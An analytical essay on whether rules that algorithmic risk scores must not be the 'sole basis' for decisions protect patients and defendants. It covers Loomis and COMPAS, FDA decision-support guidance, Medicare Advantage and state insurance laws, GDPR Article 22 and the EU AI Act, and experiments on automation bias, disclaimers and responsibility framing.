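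A doctor's position is weaker if she treats the score as the whole answer. The score estimates the risk of an overdose, but whether to refuse a drug also depends on how much pain the patient has, what else could relieve it and what stopping the drug would do. A patient also can't easily dispute the explanation that the score is usually right, but if the doctor says that two drugs interact dangerously, the patient can reply that she stopped taking one of them in March.

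### A court's attempt to apply the rule

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a risk score had too much influence on a criminal sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process.

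The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not treat it as "determinative", and that they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

So the court did ask whether the score made a difference, but it relied on the judge's own account, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The judge may have been right, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But people cannot always report their own reasons accurately. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, note a heated debate over how far the reasons people give are rationalisations after the fact. The independent factors may also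 not have been very independent of the score, because they included Loomis's criminal history and COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file.

One justice joined the ruling but wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how a judge could follow this, because if considering the score can change the sentence, the judge will sometimes have relied on it. Green points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a score has no use if it is not allowed to change any decision.

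The court's list of permitted uses has the same problem. Judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison. But if a low score keeps one offender out of prison, a similar offender with a high score goes to prison because of the score. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, all else equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely, regardless of the court's ruling.

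Hospitals can avoid some of this difficulty because a risk score has uses besides refusing treatment. A policy could allow an overdose risk score to prompt a conversation or an offer of naloxone, but forbid it to make the difference in whether a patient gets a medicine. The strictest reading would then apply only to adverse decisions, those that withhold, reduce or end care the patient wants or needs. Checking compliance would still require more than reading clinicians' notes.

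### Does the statement protect patients?

The argument that clinicians will catch the score's errors has three premises: the clinician makes the decision, has information that the score lacks, and weighs that information independently.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. A hospital that relies on the same three premises is open to the same criticism.

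The clinician may not really be making the decision, because someone else chose the threshold and designed the screen. That person may also have made it easier to refuse a drug than to approve it by requiring a phone call for approval. The American Medical Informatics Association argues in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that "clinician checks output" is not enough. It wants qualified people involved both at the bedside and in how an institution designs, approves and monitors these tools.

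A person at the end of the process can still stop some mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe software that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. When the software accused people without any human involvement, 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed the case. This wasn't an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the start, but the comparison is some evidence that human review helps. It also shows that many false accusations can get past a reviewer.

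Whether a clinician knows something the score leaves out depends a good deal on the clinician's job. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. A family doctor may know about a previous overdose that is missing from the NarxCare score. But an insurance reviewer may have only a file, and a pharmacist meeting a patient for the first time may know little beyond the prescription records that produced the score.

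The clinician also needs enough skill to use the information. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, warns that pathologists who hand over routine analysis of bone marrow samples may gradually lose the ability to recognise the software's mistakes, even though they would still be nominally in charge.

The evidence on automation bias weakens the premise of independent weighing more than any other. In the experiments, wrong scores and suggestions changed the answers of many clinicians who had other evidence in front of them. The best reply is that independence comes in degrees. The critical-care physicians who adapted poor sepsis advice, and the advanced radiology residents who rejected wrong cancer estimates, used their own judgment even though they had seen the AI's output. A clinician can weigh a score independently without ignoring it, as long as she can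 reach a different answer when the evidence warrants one.

Premises that are each true much of the time can still provide weak protection together. Suppose clinicians properly review 80% of the patients whom a score has wrongly flagged, have information that contradicts the score in half of the cases they review, and let that information outweigh the score in half of those. They would catch 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of the false flags. They would also sometimes overrule the score when it was right. A patient with a falsely low score might get no review, because nobody had proposed refusing anything.

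Human review can also serve purposes other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues share many of Green's doubts about careless oversight rules, but they defend human review when lawmakers are clear about its purpose. They identify nine roles a person can play, including explaining a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A rule that does little for accuracy might still be worth having for one of these other roles.

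A "not the sole basis" statement lets clinicians lawfully use their own judgment. A pharmacist who dispenses an opioid despite a high score can point to the statement if her employer or an investigator objects. Where the statement is binding, it also stops a hospital from openly making refusal automatic above a threshold score.

The rule also gives patients grounds for complaint. Elizabeth Amirault, who recalled a nurse practitioner telling her that her Narx Score was too high for narcotics, could have quoted Bamboo Health's own warning in reply. The complaint is much harder to make when the clinician has written down another reason, and impossible if the patient never hears about the score. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes letting algorithms make the initial judgment and bringing in human experts only on appeal. Experts would have fewer cases and perhaps more time for each, but here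 too, patients could appeal only if they knew there was something to appeal.

The statement also makes the clinician responsible, so that nobody can tell a patient that the computer decided. The blame may then fall on someone who had little control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such "scapegoating" because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control. Crootof and colleagues describe an extreme case from the US Navy. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The display showed this in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while the people responsible for the navigation system faced no known consequences.

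A vendor that puts a score at the top of the screen can still cite its sole-basis statement and say that the pharmacist should have looked further down. Green would place the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review both. A hospital could gather that evidence by hiding the score for some patients and counting the refusals.

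## How laws and regulators word the rule

Most laws limit a score's role with a word such as "solely", "primarily" or "partly". Few require a hospital or insurer to measure how often the score changes its decisions. Some laws apply to the company that makes the software, and others to an insurer or a judge. A doctor who accepts a wrong score without thinking may not break any of them.

### US device law

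The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's interpretation of them. The software can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and must not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

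A rule against relying "primarily" on a score is stricter than a rule against relying "solely" on it. A pharmacist who considers both the score and the patient's history, but gives the score more weight, relies on it primarily but not solely.

The criterion concerns what the maker intends, so no clinician can breach it. If every pharmacist in a chain followed an exempt score without looking at anything else, none would be breaking device law. The score would probably keep its exemption too, as long as the maker had designed and labelled it for independent review.

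Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to submit it to FDA before selling it. The criterion therefore gives makers a reason to say that clinicians should not rely mainly on a score, because saying so helps them avoid that review.

In nonbinding guidance, FDA recommends that makers go beyond a bare statement by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also show the clinician any problems with the particular patient's data, such as missing values.

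One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly identified who should use it. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. FDA still classifies the software as a device, because the clinician can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the test data were properly independent of the training data, or which variables most affected the recommendation.

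FDA can check for these omissions by examining the software and its labels. It is harder to tell whether the disclosures help. In the experiments described earlier, heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model, and citations made wrong answers more persuasive. FDA asks for different information, so those experiments don't test its approach directly. But a developer can usually meet the criterion without showing that clinicians who have the information reject wrong recommendations. FDA notes only that some developers may need to test usability.

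### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The most important change for risk scores concerns the third criterion, on recommendations. In the previous guidance, from 2022, FDA treated a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a diagnostic output instead of a recommendation, so software that produced one was a device no matter how well it explained its output.

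The new guidance leaves that passage out. It includes an example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but would if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

Law firms disagree about this change. Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, presents it as a change of course under which software that gives a single recommendation can fall outside the definition of a device. Covington argues that FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but chosen not to enforce it in some cases. The guidance supports Covington's reading, because software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output still fails the third criterion. FDA will not act, however, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the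 other criteria. FDA can withdraw that enforcement policy by itself, unlike the exemption, which comes from Congress. Covington also points out that FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

The firms also differ on how FDA now treats time pressure. Covington reports that FDA moved it from the third criterion to the fourth, while Cooley reports that FDA spread it across both. The guidance text now places it under the fourth, where FDA states that software for urgent decisions does not qualify because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The January 29 correction removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. But Cooley's description fits the list of examples, where FDA still often cites both criteria to explain why software for urgent decisions is a device.

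FDA has also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, noting that it increases when someone must act urgently. So automation bias and time pressure both still count. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is still a device, as is software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for deterioration.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA warned that clinicians may be more likely to accept software's answer without considering other information when it gives a single answer instead of a list. That warning, which applied to most risk scores because they give one number, is missing from the 2026 version.

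Cooley calls FDA's position on automation bias controversial because doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and FDA cites only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. That citation is weak support, but FDA could have cited better evidence. Medical experiments support its general concern about automation bias, but give less support to its claim about urgency. Pathologists working against a countdown relied on the AI more, but they did not switch from right to wrong answers more often.

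FDA's examples do not include an overdose risk score. Under the 2022 guidance, such a score would have been a device. Its maker could now argue that filling a prescription is not an emergency, so the pharmacist has time to review the score, but a pharmacist with a long queue might not have that time. Covington notes that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

### Medicare Advantage

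Insurance rules apply to the organisation that makes the decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. A federal regulation requires these plans to base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on all the factors it lists. In the current eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, these factors include Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

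The regulation does not mention algorithms, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how it applies to them in a 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end the care based on that prediction "alone".

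CMS also says the patient must no longer meet the requirements for that level of care when the services end, which the plan can establish only by reassessing the patient first. Without this condition, the word "alone" would be as weak as "sole basis".

CMS has set a standard for the coverage decision itself, so what prompted the decision matters less. Suppose software predicts that a woman will need 17 days in a nursing facility after a hip fracture. If she still qualifies for that care on day 17, her health plan must keep paying, even if the reviewer writes down reasons besides the prediction for stopping. The plan may stop paying once she no longer qualifies, even if it reassessed her only because of the prediction.

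Requiring a reassessment also makes a breach easier to prove, because the patient doesn't need to know what the reviewer was thinking. In a fast-track appeal, the plan must show that ending coverage is correct and give a specific, detailed explanation. The prediction could still influence the person who reassesses the patient, and the rule doesn't help patients who don't appeal. But unlike a second look at the score, a reassessment produces new evidence about the patient.

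CMS also forbids plans from letting AI change their coverage criteria over time or apply unpublished criteria. Patil and Graham explain in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that CMS left several proposals out of its April 2025 final rule, including an explicit ban on discriminating against members through AI. Plans still have a general duty to base decisions on the individual patient.

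### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit that began in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, of using AI to deny claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long patients would need care after a hospital stay.

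The plaintiffs, who include the estates of two patients, allege that UnitedHealth let the software's estimates override the judgment of patients' own doctors. They also allege that patients who appealed these refusals won more than 90% of the time. The company calls the lawsuit meritless. It says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care, that the company doesn't use it to make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

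Even if the 90% figure is right, it is not the software's error rate, because few people appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. InsuranceNewsNet quotes Josh Becker, a California state senator, as saying that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, which would be fewer than 100,000 appeals.

Both sides could also be partly right, if a company doctor made every final decision but the prediction changed many of them.

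In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs continue with claims that the company had broken its contracts with patients and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether it had kept that promise without interpreting Medicare's rules. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

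An insurer's statement that AI is not the sole basis for its decisions might therefore be useful to patients as a contractual promise. NarxCare's warning is probably less useful to them, since a patient at a pharmacy has no contract with its maker, Bamboo Health.

### California and other states

California passed SB 1120, one of the most detailed state laws, in 2024. According to the text in the AI-law database AGORA (*California SB 1120*, 2024), an AI tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may decide what is medically necessary, and that person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* describes the law as a ban on "relying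 solely" on AI to deny claims, though the law itself is worded differently.

The phrase "in whole or in part" in the law describes decisions that rest wholly or partly on medical necessity. It doesn't limit how much weight a physician may give the AI tool, though it can be misread as a ban on even partial reliance. A physician who reads the file and then follows the software every time might comply. A regulator could object that the software had "supplanted" the provider's decision-making, which the law forbids, but the law doesn't define "supplanted".

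Another clause prohibits a tool from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". Almost any risk score could pass this test, because a model trained on a group of patients still calculates each score from the individual patient's age, diagnoses or prescriptions.

A much stricter clause requires insurers to ensure the tool does not "directly or indirectly" harm the patient. Read literally, the clause would cover a wrong refusal that a physician signed after seeing a misleading score. The regulator would still need to show that the score contributed to the refusal.

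California law gives regulators some ways to check how insurers use AI tools. Insurers must open the tools to inspection and periodically review their performance and outcomes. When an insurer refuses care, it must explain the clinical reasons and give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The regulator can fine a health plan for each failure to comply. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats these duties for the insurers the department supervises. A June 2026 copy of the statute, Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01*, lists no amendments after SB 1120.

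Other states word the rule more briefly. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients and providers. Maryland instead regulates the tool's inputs, which must include the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

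Arizona's legislature began with a bill about AI but removed the references to it. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the final law requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule therefore covers a nurse's recommendation as well as a computer's, which is sensible if wrong advice from a person misleads doctors about as much as wrong advice from software. Proving that a doctor's judgment was not independent would be difficult, though computer records might show that the doctor closed the file after a few seconds.

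Texas has the strictest wording. Its law forbids companies that review requests for care from using an automated decision system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". If a reviewer sees a high score and refuses treatment partly because of it, the system has arguably made part of the determination. A company could argue that the system only supplied information and that the reviewer made the whole decision. If courts accepted that argument, the Texas rule would permit much the same conduct as Nebraska's.

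More states passed laws in 2026:

- Iowa allows AI to do the initial review of a request, but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it, according to Becker's' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.
- Washington's law took effect in June. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* reports that AI may never be the "sole means" of refusing care there, and that insurers must file annual reports on denials made with its help.
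- Indiana does not let insurers use AI as the sole basis for cutting a claim to a cheaper billing code unless a health professional reviews it.
- Utah will require reviewers to use independent medical judgment from January 2027.
- Georgia will prohibit AI from issuing a refusal before a qualified person has reviewed it, also from January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Most of these laws restrict only adverse decisions, so software may still approve care without a person's involvement. That seems reasonable if the main worry is that patients will lose treatment they need. Washington's reports could also reveal patterns that individual files can't, such as a sudden rise in denials after an insurer adopts a new tool.

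Federal law exempts health plans from state insurance laws when employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these plans cover most workers insured through their jobs. PYMNTS reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to override most state regulation of AI by restricting federal funds or suing states. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, and states continued to pass these laws after it was signed.

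### A rule against discrimination

A federal civil rights regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, limits the use of scores regardless of how much weight they receive. It prohibits health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The California Department of Insurance explains that the term covers both AI and non-automated tools, including those that insurers use to approve treatment.

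These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure one of these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. A hospital that displays NarxCare's overdose score would probably have to consider that score, because its inputs include sex and age. The regulation doesn't ban such inputs, and a model can legitimately use age to predict a disease that becomes more common with age.

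If a score is systematically too high for one group and clinicians follow it, the hospital may be responsible even though a clinician reviewed every case and made the final decision. A regulator could look for a breach by comparing the score's errors and the resulting refusals across groups, and by asking what the hospital did to find the problem. This is more practical than reconstructing a clinician's reasons, but it would not detect a score that misleads clinicians equally often about every group.

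The ban on discrimination took effect in July 2024, and the duties to identify and reduce risks followed in May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulations that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. Apart from that, the ruling left the duties on decision support tools in place, though the government could change them through new regulations.

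### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known legal use of "solely". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

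Guidance from European data protection authorities in 2018 says that human involvement puts a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. If any involvement were enough, a hospital could avoid the article by asking someone to click "confirm".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her credit score. SCHUFA maintained that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

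The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was concerned that otherwise the bank might be unable to explain the score, while the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so because it had not made the decision.

The same reasoning might apply to a company that supplies overdose scores to pharmacies, if pharmacists almost always refuse patients with high scores. Adding a sole-basis statement would not then exempt the company from Article 22, because the test is how strongly pharmacists draw on the score. It is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling from loans to medicine, where clinicians usually have other evidence and a professional duty to consider it.

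A claimant could use a pattern of decisions as evidence, which is easier to obtain than a clinician's private reasons. But the pattern can be misleading, because clinicians might have refused many of the same patients without seeing the score.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal kept the word "solely".

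The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

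Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies before anyone has made a mistake. An inspector could check whether a screen has an override button or whether the instructions describe the system's limits. But the article sets no maximum for how often users may follow wrong outputs, and a maker could argue that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough to make users aware of it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, the Act usually requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require this for medical risk scores.

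These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage and pricing health insurance. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so the later date will apply to many hospital risk scores.

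### A judicial version

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* is the best-known attempt by a court to write such a rule. The court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score but not to treat it as "determinative", and it accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that the score had made no difference.

The court also required a written warning in any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must tell the judge, among other things, that the company keeps its formula for the score secret, that no study had yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

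Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score without knowing how COMPAS weighed his answers. The court replied that he could check whether the answers and public records behind the score were accurate. But a defendant whose answers are accurate could still receive a misleading score. FDA asks more of makers who want an exemption, since a clinician should also be able to understand how the software reached its recommendation.

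The ruling binds judges in Wisconsin but not hospitals. A defendant who thinks a score was determinative has little evidence beyond the judge's stated reasons, and a judge who has read the ruling knows to mention other factors in those reasons.

### The wordings compared

The table ranks the main wordings from weakest to strictest by how much they let a score influence an adverse decision. The order is partly a judgment, especially for Texas, where the meaning of "partly" is debatable. It also does not account for enforcement. The table omits the discrimination rule because that rule does not limit how heavily anyone may rely on a score.

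| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (not yet in force for high-risk systems) | Users can "remain aware" of automation bias and override the system | Mainly the maker | The design and instructions |
| FDA's fourth criterion | The maker does not intend clinicians to "rely primarily" on the software | The maker | Labels, marketing and the software itself |
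| Nebraska and Iowa | AI is not the "sole basis" for a refusal | Insurers | A file with no other ground or no human review |
| California | A qualified professional decides after considering the individual case | Insurers | An audit that finds no real review |
| Arizona, and Utah from 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | Insurers and their reviewers | Records of how long the reviewer spent on the file |
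| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | No decision based "solely" on automation, including a score on which others draw "strongly", unless an exception applies | Organisations that decide, and sometimes the score's supplier | Decisions that almost always follow the score |
| Medicare Advantage | A prediction "alone" cannot end care, and the patient must no longer qualify for it | Insurers | The patient's condition when care ends |
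| *Loomis* | The score is not "determinative" | Wisconsin judges | The judge's stated reasons |
| Texas | AI does not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Companies that review requests for care | Evidence that the system contributed to the refusal |

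## Do statements, warnings and training change what clinicians do?

No published trial seems to have tested whether a sole-basis statement changes how clinicians use a risk score. Such a trial would show the statement to a random half of the clinicians using an existing score and compare the two groups' decisions. Bamboo Health's warnings about NarxCare and many of the laws described above therefore depend on an effect that appears to be untested.

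The closest study is a Veterans Health Administration (VA) trial of policy wording. In March 2018, the VA told its medical centres to review the case of every opioid patient whose STORM risk score was in the top 1%. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, a random half of the centres received a notice that also said centres completing too few reviews would need additional support and oversight. *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* gives the cut-off as 97% of reviews. The added passage was meant to get the reviews done, which the VA can count, and didn't address how much weight a reviewer should give the score. But the trial shows that a health system can randomise the wording of a policy on a score it already uses.

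The remaining evidence comes from experiments with written cases or simple visual tasks, and many of the participants were not clinicians.

### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with features of two diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

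Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the warning had no effect because the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the usual 0.30. That comparison is shaky because a student choosing between two options either switches or doesn't, whereas someone estimating a number can move part of the way towards the advice. Still, if students reject the advice about 85% of the time, a warning can do little to reduce their reliance on it. The general practitioners mentioned earlier moved 54% of the way towards a cancer risk score, so they had more room to become cautious.

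The trial's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so if students switch 15.3% of the time without a warning, the rate with one could plausibly be from about 8% to 32%. The researchers also made every case ambiguous, so the AI's advice was never clearly wrong. The trial could therefore show whether students followed the AI less, but not whether they became better at spotting its mistakes.

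In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked laypeople to imagine they were clinicians and decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. Participants only had to judge whether each sample had more dark or light cells. The supposed AI gave correct advice except on one type of sample, with a 60–40 split between the colours, where it was always wrong and its mistakes were plain to see.

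In the second experiment, all 198 participants read that AI can help to reduce human error. Half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and make wrong recommendations. This general warning reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%.

The third experiment, with 243 new participants, used the same warning and added a group that worked without AI. Partway through, the researchers switched the AI off for everyone who had it.

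| Group | Errors on misleading samples, AI on | Errors on the same type, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Participants made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI, even though they could have seen the right answer by looking. The warning may have helped after the AI was turned off. The unwarned group still made the AI's characteristic mistake more often than people who had never used it, and the warned group did not clearly do so. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant at that stage either. The results with the AI on matter more for a hospital, because clinicians normally see the score when they decide.

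Vicente and Matute can't explain why the same message worked in one experiment and not in the next. Perhaps its effect is modest, and by chance looked larger in the first experiment and didn't show up in the second.

Their first experiment, with 175 university students, suggests that wording matters. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a third group nothing. The groups' error rates on misleading samples were 13%, 20% and 29%. Only the group told "20% wrong" did clearly better than the group told nothing, although "80% correct" conveys the same fact.

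Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger message. They asked 131 laypeople to sort geometric shapes or tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, first alone and then, on another day, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell below 50%, and then recovered. The researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also advised half of them to use the advice but remain cautious, and to decide for themselves when to rely on it. Clinicians receive a similar instruction in a sole-basis statement.

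Participants who received the sceptical instruction accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 86%. When Peters and Scharlau accounted for how well each person had done alone, the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and lost about as much from wrong advice. The effect was tiny, but it fits the pattern described earlier, in which a warning makes people discount a score whether it is right or wrong. Only one of the four versions of the experiment favoured the sceptical instruction.

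The best evidence in favour of disclaimers comes from a larger experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, for which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 laypeople to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. For about 100 participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

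On the logic questions, the reminder seems to have helped in both directions:

| When the advice differed from the participant's first answer | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was correct | 66% | 71% |
| Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | 44% | 56% |
| Rate of following correct advice divided by rate of following wrong advice | 1.17 | 1.62 |

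The ratio in the last row matters most. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. A warning that only made people more suspicious could reduce both rates without changing the ratio much, so the rise from 1.17 to 1.62 suggests that participants became better at telling good advice from bad. The reminder did this better than two more elaborate designs that Bo and colleagues tested, one of which highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high. They also cite an earlier classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' over-reliance on a language model's wrong guidance.

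This result may be luck, because it comes from only two logic questions and the *p*-value for the ratio was 0.04 in an experiment with many comparisons. The reminder did not clearly raise the share of correct final answers. On the bean jars, participants who saw it moved less towards the advice on average, but the ratio did not clearly improve. Everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may itself make people think harder. Clinicians using a risk score rarely have to do this. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed message would keep working for people who see it every day.

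These results are consistent with a general warning helping slightly on some tasks, but they give no reason to expect it to prevent most of the harm from a wrong score. None of the four studies tested practising clinicians.

### Telling physicians that they are responsible

A sole-basis statement also implies that the decision belongs to the clinician. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested whether telling physicians who is responsible affects their diagnoses. They randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. After giving a diagnosis and a confidence rating, the physician saw a diagnosis and reasoning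 from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

The groups differed only in what they were shown about responsibility:

- The control group saw nothing about it.
- In the full responsibility group, the physician alone was accountable.
- In the equal responsibility group, accountability was shared equally between the physician and the AI side.
- In the dynamic responsibility group, cues about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

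Physicians in the last three groups read a statement at the start and saw a matching prompt before they made a final diagnosis.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
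| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Full responsibility is the closest of these to a sole-basis statement, and it had no detectable effect. But the trial included so few physicians that it could have missed a gain or loss of almost nine points.

The last column measures calibration as the gap between confidence and accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It probably compares a physician's average confidence with the share of cases the physician got right, because a gap of 0.040 calculated answer by answer would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. If the gap does compare averages, a small one means that a physician has a realistic idea of how often they are right, but not necessarily of which answers are wrong.

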